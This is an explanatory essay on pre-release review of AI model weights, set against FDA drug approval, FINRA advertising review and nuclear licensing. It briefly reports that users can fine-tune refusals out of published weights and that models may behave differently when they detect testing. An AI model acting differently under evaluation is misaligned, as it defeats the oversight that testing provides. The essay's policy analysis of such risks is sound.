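# Drug, broker-advertising and nuclear approval as models for reviewing AI model weights before release

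## What does it mean to review model weights before release?

Pre-release review of model weights is a proposed form of AI regulation in which someone outside the company would examine a trained AI model before the developer publishes the file that holds it. In stronger versions, the reviewer could forbid publication. The United States already has similar rules in other fields. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. Stockbrokers must file some of their advertisements with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by a federal agency. An electricity company needs a federal licence before it runs a nuclear reactor. These are all forms of pre-clearance, in which someone must show something to a reviewer before releasing or using it. How well any of them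 would fit AI depends a good deal on what weights are and what happens once people outside the company have them.

### Weights and who holds them

The models behind today's chatbots are very long calculations. They turn a piece of text into numbers, combine those with billions of other numbers called weights, and produce a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The weights are set during training, not chosen by engineers. The model predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes a vast amount of computing, but copying the finished weights takes almost none because they are stored as files. Ten billion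 weights at two bytes each take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, though the largest models are many times bigger.

Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it, for instance, to make a model refuse to help with a weapon, but outsiders can use it for any purpose. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, collected public comments on open models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* cites a comment about researchers who worked from the published weights of Mistral 7B, a small language model, and cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

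Under hosted access, a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, and users send text in and get text back. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. NTIA describes options between these. Under structured access, rules set who may run a model, who may fine-tune it and who may build products on it. Under staged release, the developer widens access step by step while watching for harm. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, told the agency that developers who plan to publish weights should first offer a secured form of access, and publish only if no substantial harm has emerged after enough time.

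### What publication gives up

The developer of a hosted model can monitor it for abuse, close an abuser's account, add a filter or switch the model off. Anthropic had to switch off two models in June 2026 after a Commerce Department order and restored one of them within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

Withdrawing approval does not work on model weights that strangers have already downloaded. A government could order a website to take the file down, but the copies on private machines would still run. Each copy is as good as the original and never runs out, and its holder can pass it on. Drugs are easier to withdraw. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the FDA can take a drug off the market after approving it, which makes the approval reversible in practice. This works because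 tablets pass through pharmacies and the supply dwindles once the factory stops.

Developers also lose control of a model's safeguards when they release its weights. Some safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers and do not come with the download. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and a user who has the file can try to train them out. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gives three reasons for regulating frontier models. One is that the models may spread fast, and people can then get round the safeguards. A developer may attach legal terms that forbid harmful uses, but it cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, so it will seldom know when someone breaks the terms.

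That blindness affects what a review has to cover. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to keep assessing a model after release, because new techniques can draw more out of it than the first tests showed, and to update its safeguards accordingly. This is ordinary maintenance with hosted access, but a developer that has published the weights may learn something alarming and be unable to update the safeguards. A review of weights therefore has to settle in advance many questions that a medicines regulator can partly leave for later. It also has to consider the model as users are likely to alter it, as well as the version the developer submits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in July that within 18 months dangerous hacking abilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats could be present in open models that no government controls (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis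 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He added that the big laboratories' own closed models would bring risks as well.

Stopping every release would also sacrifice the benefits of openness. Commenters told NTIA that outsiders can examine open models for flaws, academics can study how they work inside, and small firms can build on them at lower cost. The agency also noted that American limits would leave the risks in place unless other countries able to build such models adopted similar limits. And it warned about drawing the line by size. People already make sexual abuse imagery with open models well under ten billion weights, the threshold in the US definition of a "dual-use foundation model" (roughly, a broadly capable model that could do serious harm), so a review confined to large models would miss these smaller ones.

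### From notice to licence

Pre-clearance comes in four main forms, here in order from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the developer must do | When the weights may go out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the authority, perhaps with test results | As soon as it has told them |
| Filing and waiting | Hand over the model or the evidence, then hold back for a set period | When the period ends, unless the reviewer objects |
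| Approval | Run the required tests and submit the results | Only after the reviewer says yes |
| Licence with continuing inspection | Win approval, then keep to conditions and admit inspectors | Only after a yes, which the authority can later suspend or withdraw |

The biggest step is from filing to approval, because it reverses the default, meaning what happens if the reviewer's time runs out with no decision. Under filing and waiting, the product can go ahead, while under approval it stays off the market. A short-staffed office will therefore let products through without a decision in the first system and build up a queue in the second.

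Continuing inspection is less useful for open-weight models than for nuclear plants. Inspectors can return to the same plant for decades, but they could not visit everyone who runs a model after its weights are published. They could still visit the developer to see how it guards and tests its next model.

Real proposals do not always fit in one row of the table. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published within eight days of each other. Both plans involve experts testing a model, but only Anthropic's gives anyone the power to refuse deployment. It would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, whereas OpenAI's has an outside evaluator who cannot block deployment.

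That power is half of what scholars mean by approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before some further step, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The regime needs both required testing and a veto. A reporting duty gives the regulator test results but no veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it gave officials no power to approve or reject the models. An official who could ban a model on a hunch would have a veto without the required testing.

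Making approval depend on testing changes how firms behave. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more, and in the way the regulator prefers. A drug company also expects to submit another drug before long, and a good reputation with the agency can improve that drug's chances of approval and shorten the wait. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. For AI, the incentive from future business would be strongest for a large company that plans to release more models, and probably much weaker for a small group that publishes one set of weights and moves on.

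Approval regulation also rests on conditions that the drug industry happens to meet. The regulator can identify the product and its maker. Tests can measure the risk, because doctors know most of what can go wrong with a drug (liver damage, for example) and trials are large enough to count how often it does. Outsiders can see whether a firm is testing or developing a product, which is easier when there are not too many firms. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all these conditions, and weights show why. An unaltered weights file is as definite as a drug molecule, but a user who fine-tunes it creates a different file, perhaps with different abilities, and the regulator has to decide whether the old approval covers it.

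### Two ways to be wrong

Any reviewer who can say no can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a product that turns out to do serious harm, as when a driving examiner passes a learner who soon runs a red light and hits a cyclist. A false refusal blocks or delays a product that would have done more good than harm, as when the examiner fails a careful driver, who then has to turn down a job she cannot reach by bus. The local paper reports the crash but not the job she turned down.

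The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* bases its argument on that difference. Its main example is propranolol, a beta blocker, which is a type of heart medicine. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials tend to refuse approval because they are blamed for harmful drugs but not for late ones.

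The argument about blame is a good one, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't apply to officials who review AI. But wrongful approval and wrongful refusal differ more for open weights than for drugs. An agency can reverse a refusal a month later, but it can't recall weights once they are published. The public could also still use a refused model if the developer offered hosted access. The loss would fall mainly on people who need the weights themselves, such as researchers and small firms, and on developers who exist to publish openly, and a long delay may be as bad for these groups as a ban.

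### Five points of comparison

How often a regime makes either mistake depends on its design, which differs from regime to regime on five points. The review standard is what the applicant must show, and how convincingly. Showing that an advertisement is not misleading is much easier than showing that a reactor is safe, and "safe" is even harder to define for a general-purpose model. The review clock is the time the reviewer has, by law or by published target. The same essay compares the 10 to 15 years that a drug typically takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. The comparison is a little unfair, because the drug figure includes research and trials as well as the agency's review, but even a six-month review would use up a large part of such a model's life.

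Another point is who does the reviewing. Reviewers may be civil servants or the staff of a self-regulatory organisation, a private body like FINRA that makes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. A regulator may also delegate the work to a private firm or to the applicant's own employees, which is called delegated review. Secrecy matters because reviewers have to see what the applicant hides from its rivals. With AI, that could include the unpublished weights, which a thief could use as fully as the owner. The fifth point is the record of failures, both the harmful products a regime allowed and the good ones it delayed.

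Several well-known people have already proposed an existing body as a model for overseeing AI. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment and an agency able to recall flawed systems, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, took up the FDA comparison in October 2026. He wants developers to prove safety before release instead of releasing first and watching what happens, as they do today, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and would give government the power to block a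 release. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, chose FINRA, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks on countries' civilian nuclear programmes but does not clear products for sale. The idea goes back to OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), and Altman named the agency again in July 2026 when he called for a US-led international forum on AI standards. Others reject pre-approval altogether. The Trump administration has publicly resisted an "FDA for AI", though its officials concede in private that a completely hands-off approach will not last, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The essay that tells the propranolol story would have government support voluntary testing and respond quickly to concrete threats, because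 it holds that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot withstand the wait for permission as big companies can.

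## How does the FDA approve drugs, and how has it erred?

The FDA's control over a medicine begins years before the drug reaches a pharmacy. Suppose a company has found a compound that eases swollen joints in rats and wants to turn it into an arthritis pill. It needs the FDA's agreement twice, first to test the pill on people and later to sell it. The trial can begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but the company can't sell the pill until the FDA approves it in writing.

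### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

To start human testing, the company files an investigational new drug application. The FDA expects the application to include animal test results, including any signs of serious toxicity, as well as the trial plans and details of how the company makes the compound. Under the federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, without needing FDA approval, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or gives the go-ahead sooner. No doctor may give the drug to a trial participant until the application takes effect.

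Human testing then runs in three phases. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can see how much the body tolerates. In phase 2, up to several hundred people with the disease take it, and researchers look for early signs of benefit and settle on a dose. Phase 3 is the most expensive and involves several hundred to about 3,000 patients over one to four years. Researchers usually assign patients at random to the new pill or to a comparison, either a dummy pill or an existing drug, and try to keep everyone from knowing who got which. Arthritis pain comes and goes, and many people feel better after taking any pill, so without a comparison group the company could not tell whether the drug had helped. By the FDA's figures, only 25 to 30 percent of drugs in phase 3 move on to the next stage.

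Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company does, though in less detail. By the end of phase 2, the FDA and the company should also have met to discuss what the main trial has to show.

If the results are good, the company submits a new drug application containing the trial reports, manufacturing data and proposed label. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the review timetable, which the agency negotiated with the companies whose fees help pay for the reviews. For a drug with a new active ingredient, staff first take 60 days to check that the application is complete, and they can refuse to file one that isn't. By day 74, they write to the company about any problems they have spotted. Around the middle of the review, they call with an update, including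 any major safety concerns. They may also inspect the factories and consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose votes the agency doesn't have to follow. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application. The company can fix these problems and resubmit, and the agency aims to answer within two or six months, depending on the kind of resubmission.

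Testing continues after approval because even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a three-in-four chance of producing no cases. After approval, the company must keep reporting harmful reactions and allowing inspectors into its factories, and it often has to run further trials, known as phase 4. If these reveal problems, the FDA can change the label or take the drug off the market.

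### What the company has to prove

Since 1962, a company has had to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for applicants, gives the legal definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts and allow such experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug does what its label claims under the conditions the label describes. The arthritis company doesn't have to show that its pill beats every painkiller already on sale, or that it helps most of the people who take it. But the benefit has to matter to patients. A very large trial can detect a tiny improvement, and the FDA judges for itself whether an improvement of that size is worth having.

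The FDA prefers trials that measure how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. These trials can take years, so the agency sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the real benefit, such as a tumour's size on a scan. Some surrogates have a proven link to the benefit, while others are only "reasonably likely" to predict it. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on one of these less certain surrogates, and it usually expects the company to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

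All drugs have adverse effects, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. The greater the risk, the larger and more certain the benefit has to be. Doctors accept cancer drugs that cause hair loss and heart damage, for example, but nobody would approve an arthritis pill with those effects.

For decades a company normally needed two successful trials, because a useless drug may pass one trial by chance but will seldom pass two. In 1997 Congress let the FDA make exceptions and accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" from elsewhere. In February 2026 then-commissioner Marty Makary announced that a single main trial would be the default for most drugs. Turow (2026) notes in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* that Makary made the announcement in a two-page journal article, without formal guidance or rulemaking, which left the policy easy to reverse.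 Makary resigned in May, and his co-author, Vinay Prasad, had also left the agency by June.

The policy has continued without them. The June 2026 draft guide explains how a company can rely on one trial, and the law firm Latham & Watkins reads it as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default (*FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Either the trial must be highly persuasive, with a broad group of patients, few dropouts and a clear effect on something as serious as death or lasting disability, or the company must bring strong evidence from outside it. If the arthritis pill belonged to a family of drugs that had already succeeded in good trials, those trials might count as that evidence, as might a cancer drug's earlier success against a later stage of the same cancer.

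It is hard to say how firmly the FDA will hold to this. The guide is a draft, and even final guidance of this kind does not bind the agency. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned two other policies that Makary and Prasad had announced in journal articles, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Diamantas is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner will return as acting commissioner, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports.

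In practice the change began long before the announcement. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogues 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. From 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness has become weaker. The number of studies alone can't establish that, because one large, careful trial may provide better evidence than two poor ones. But fewer trials usually means fewer patients, so more of the rare harms will be discovered only after the drug is on sale.

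### Ten months, six months, or two

The FDA aims to act on 90 percent of applications within a target time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, which is reserved for drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. Both are counted from the end of a 60-day completeness check. If the arthritis company applies on 1 January, it can expect an answer by about 2 January of the following year, or by early September with priority. If its drug used an active ingredient the agency already knew, the count would start the day the application arrived, and the standard target would be 1 November. A major new study submitted during the review can add three months, but only once per review.

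These are targets for the FDA's own work, and a company still can't sell its drug without approval if the agency misses one. For fiscal year 2023 applications, the FDA met at least 90 percent of its deadlines in eight of ten categories. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep the ten- and six-month targets, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes for 2028-2032*.

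To speed up some reviews, Makary announced national priority vouchers in June 2025, promising a decision in one to two months for drugs that served one of five national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. McGovern (2026) explains in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that companies could submit parts of the application as they finished them and talk to staff more often. A council then discussed the review team's recommendation with senior leaders, but the usual part of the agency still made the final decision under the same legal standard. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than a normal review would have allowed.

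Critics saw favouritism in the programme, because some of the companies had met demands from President Trump, such as cutting prices. They also questioned its rigour. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department, which oversees the FDA, disputes this, saying the pilot continues. But the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and its career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting.

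It is too early to know whether the fast reviews missed anything, as Vioxx was sold for five years before it was withdrawn. The vouchers are also a poor guide to how fast a regulator could review a product from scratch, because they shortened only the review of evidence from trials that had already taken years. The FDA has also started trying to speed up the work that comes before review. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reports a September pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner.

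### Drugs the FDA should perhaps have stopped

Merck designed Vioxx, a pill much like the one in the example, to relieve arthritis pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, with no visible rise in heart attacks. In 2000 Merck published a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. About 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because nobody in it had taken a placebo. The FDA and Merck did not add the finding to the label until April 2002.

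The heart and stroke risk from Vioxx emerged in a trial meant to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied the extra risk seen in trials to the number of people who took the drug, but even a tenth as many cases would be a disaster.

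It is harder to fault the reviewers who approved Vioxx in 1999, because the trials they had showed no clear sign of the danger. The worse failure was the four years between the first warning and the withdrawal, when the agency had to negotiate over the label because it lacked the power to order a change. Congress gave it that power in 2007. Even when they had all the evidence, experts disagreed on whether the drug should be on sale. In February 2005 an advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

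Doubts about Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, arose before the FDA approved it. Biogen ran two identical phase 3 trials and stopped both in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis of the full data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial found no benefit. When the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, because the drug cleared clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients.

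Biogen first priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40 percent of patients on the high dose, most of whom had no symptoms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. Aduhelm did far less harm than Vioxx, and a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed the disease modestly in a large trial, so targeting amyloid was not absurd. Still, the FDA had two trials that measured how patients fared, and when their results conflicted, it approved the drug based on brain scans instead.

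Under accelerated approval, a company promises to finish testing its drug later, and companies often break such promises. When Biogen gave up on Aduhelm, it also ended the trial that was supposed to confirm the drug's benefit. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg followed the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, by both ordinary and accelerated routes, and counted 85 commitments to further studies. Five years later, Carpenter and Ezell report, the companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another eight for review, leaving 51, or 60 percent, neither fulfilled nor submitted. A company that is already selling its drug has little to gain from a study that might find something wrong with it. The FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug, but the threat is weak when patients depend on the drug.

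Deadlines may be another source of error. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn on the review deadlines that Congress and the FDA introduced in 1992. Approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs it approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label. The number of drugs was small, so the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to about 28.

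FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study had some dates wrong and that the link was no longer statistically significant with the dates corrected. The authors fixed the errors and stood by the pattern. Carpenter and other colleagues found it again in 2012, in a fuller analysis that also counted safety alerts. Nobody disputes that approvals bunch up before the deadline. It is less certain that haste causes the later problems, because difficult drugs with doubtful data also tend to keep reviewers busy until the last week. If haste is part of the cause, a regulator with a short deadline for reviewing AI models should expect the same problems.

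### Drugs that came late

The opposite criticism, that the FDA demands too much before approving drugs, goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 studied the 1962 law that added a requirement to prove that drugs work. About 40 new drugs a year were introduced before the law, and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and weighed the loss against the money patients no longer wasted on useless medicines. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

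Critics pointed out that other countries also had fewer new drugs in the 1960s, perhaps because chemists had already found the easy ones. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which regulated more lightly. The number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. So American regulation probably caused a good part of the decline, but Peltzman's before-and-after comparison had overstated its effect.

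Other researchers measured delay. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, found that of the drugs that reached both Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, about twice as many were introduced first in Britain as in the United States. He named this gap the "drug lag", and it lasted well into the 1980s. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, puts the median review in the late 1980s at 29 months, with more than 70 percent of new medicines first sold abroad and almost 60 percent on sale there for over a year before Americans could get them. BIO lobbies for faster reviews, and the FDA did not cause all of the lag, since companies choose where to apply first. Still, the FDA has since cut its reviews to about a year, so much of the wait was unnecessary.

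The beta blockers that opponents of an "FDA for AI" cite are a strong example of delay, because the drugs do save lives. Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 Americans a year. But practolol is an awkward example, because within five years of its launch by a British company in 1970, doctors found that it damaged some patients' eyes, blinding a few, and scarred the lining of the abdomen. The company withdrew the tablets. Other beta blockers did not cause these injuries, so the general argument about delay still holds, but Wardell's estimate left out the patients practolol would have injured.

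Thalidomide is the best-known case of harm that a delay prevented. Doctors in dozens of countries gave this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness from the late 1950s, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often missing arms or legs. The American application reached Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, in September 1960. She found the safety data thin and kept asking for more, later citing reports of nerve damage in adults, until the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. Seventeen American children were born with the defects, some because the US company had given tablets to doctors as an experiment. West Germany had around 5,000 cases with less than a third of the US population, a rate that would have meant about 15,000 cases in the United States.

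A study of the drug lag would have counted Kelsey's 14 months as pure delay if thalidomide had turned out to be harmless. An estimate that counts only the good drugs will therefore always show that the regulator causes deaths. But Kelsey held thalidomide back under an older safety law, which gave her no power to demand proof that it worked. Congress added the effectiveness rule later, in 1962, partly because of the scandal. Thalidomide is therefore a good argument for checking drugs before they go on sale, but it doesn't rebut Peltzman's complaint about the effectiveness rule.

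In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the benefits and harms of the faster reviews that followed the user-fee law of 1992. They estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had taken about 56,000 years, even if all of that harm was blamed on the faster reviews. The estimate leaves out drugs that did damage but stayed on sale. It is still a serious argument for a quick regulator, though not for doing without one, because the FDA still required trials and only reviewed them faster. By then the drug lag had largely reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, compared with 366 for its European counterpart, and that nearly two-thirds of the drugs both had approved since 2001 reached Americans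 first.

### What makes drug approval workable

Drugs roughly meet the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell set for approval regulation. In 2024 they found that frontier AI did not meet most of them, though they added that this could change.

Approval requires an identifiable product. With a drug, the regulator can then pool the experience of thousands of patients. There was no agreed measure of which frontier models were risky enough to regulate, and people constantly altered the models by fine-tuning them and adding software that lets them use tools or carry out long tasks. A bad result from one version might reveal little about the next. Identifying the product has become harder since 2024, at least for open-weight models, because users have published tens of thousands of altered versions of popular models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

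The regulator also has to know which firms to regulate. This was fairly easy for AI in 2024, when the main developers were well known. Carpenter and Ezell thought the industry might stay small because training costs were rising fast, but might not because better methods were making a given level of ability cheaper to reach. In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, published the weights of R1, which was built with cheaper methods and came close to the best American models at mathematics and coding. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. An American regulator would have known about DeepSeek but would have had no authority over it.

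Measuring the risk was the weakest point. Carpenter and Ezell argue that doctors can list nearly everything that might go wrong with a drug, but that nobody could do this for AI, let alone estimate how likely each harm is. In red teaming, the usual method, experts attack a model to find its flaws, but they look only for dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also raise the possibility that a model might behave well in tests and differently in use, a problem that doesn't arise with drugs. Joe Needham and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that this is a practical worry, showing that leading models could often tell a test from a real conversation, though less reliably than people could.

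Outsiders must be able to see that testing has taken place. Drug companies register their compounds with the FDA before human trials and run the trials in hospitals, with doctors and statisticians including some from outside the company. AI developers tested their models in private in 2024, kept uneven records and had good commercial reasons to share little. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with American banking, where government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. Europe has since moved closer to the drug model. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, keep documentation and report serious incidents. The United States moved away from the drug model when it dropped the Biden order on reporting test results.

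Lastly, the regulator must be able to enforce its limits. An unapproved drug is hard to sell widely because insurers won't pay for it and doctors risk their licences by prescribing it, so insurers and doctors do much of the FDA's enforcement. AI had nothing similar in 2024. The best substitute was the amount of computing power that frontier training needs, which makes a large training run hard to hide from the company that rents out the machines. That might help a regulator catch a developer who trains a powerful model in secret, but it would help much less against someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights on a few rented chips.

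Some of these conditions did not exist before the FDA did. Companies register their trials because the law makes them, and drug testing developed alongside the agency that demanded it. AI regulation might grow in the same way, but it would need time. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI, lists several things governments should work on before applying it.

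## What does FINRA check before a broker's advertisement is used?

FINRA's reviewers have a simpler task than the FDA's. They read advertisements and judge whether investors would get a fair picture, which requires no clinical trials. But FINRA receives most of the advertisements it reviews only after the public has seen them, and it never receives many others.

FINRA's members are broker-dealers, firms that trade shares, bonds and other securities for customers or for themselves. Nearly every broker-dealer that deals with the public has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes violations. In 2024 it expelled four firms and ordered $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC in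 effect delegates the supervision of brokers to FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC has the final say on FINRA's rules.

### Who reads what, and when

FINRA's advertising rule, *2210. Communications with the Public*, sorts written material by audience. A retail communication goes to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days, and correspondence goes to 25 or fewer. An institutional communication goes only to institutions, such as government bodies and large pension plans. A firm can't treat a document as institutional if it has reason to believe the recipient will pass it on to ordinary investors. The firm doesn't have to investigate, but once it learns that a client is forwarding its material, FINRA expects it to treat later material for that client as retail until the forwarding stops.

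The firm does the first check itself. A registered principal, meaning a manager with FINRA's qualification for supervisors, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses or files it. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt, as is material that neither recommends nor promotes anything. A firm can also skip this approval if it makes no material changes to a piece that another firm has filed and that received a favourable letter from FINRA.

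After that, the timing depends on who is advertising and what they are selling.

| Retail material | When the firm must file it | Can the firm use it before FINRA answers? |
|---|---|---|
| A new firm's public advertising, for its first year | 10 business days before first use | Yes, once the 10 days are up |
| Fund advertisements that use the fund company's own rankings, and advertisements for security futures (contracts to trade shares at a later date) | 10 business days before first use | No, it must wait and make any changes FINRA asks for |
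| Most other fund advertisements, and those for certain complex products | Within 10 business days after first use | Yes |
| Most other advertisements, such as one recommending a single company's shares | Never | Yes, though FINRA can demand a copy in a spot check |

FINRA can also order a firm that has broken the rule to file its material in advance for a set time. But firms don't have to file press releases that go only to journalists, reprints of independent articles, or new editions of a filed fact sheet in which only the figures have changed. They also don't have to refile an advertisement if they only change its colours or lay it out for a phone. FINRA can allow this because a reader can easily see whether the text has changed. It is much harder to tell by looking whether a change to a model's weights matters.

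### The standard and the letter

Every communication must be fair and balanced and give investors a sound basis for judging the facts. Firms may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims, or leave out a material fact if that would mislead. They also can't put a warning in a footnote if that would make the investment harder to understand. These standards apply to all three classes of material, including advertisements that firms don't file. A firm is as responsible for text written by AI as for text written by its staff.

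The rule also bans predictions of how an investment will perform. For years it had three narrow exceptions, one of them for price targets in research reports. In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth, for projected and targeted returns. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, sets out the conditions. The firm must have written procedures to ensure that a projection suits its likely audience, must explain the assumptions and risks, and must record where the figures came from. In general it still can't show projections to the mass public. FINRA first suggested this exception in February 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commissioners suspended that approval within days, and FINRA had to file again in February 2026.

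When a firm files an advertisement, a FINRA analyst reads it and replies by letter. Three letters from 2019, all about sample reports from the investment software fi360, show how the replies vary. FINRA charged $125 to review a seven-page report and found that it "appears consistent with applicable standards" (*Advertising Regulation Department Review Letter*, 2019). It charged $205 to review an 18-page report, which it passed with a comment about how recent the performance figures had to be. It charged $585 to review a 56-page report and required changes because the report covered money market funds without the warnings that SEC rules require. In that third letter, FINRA also said it was not commenting on the software itself or on whether the software's output suited any particular investment.

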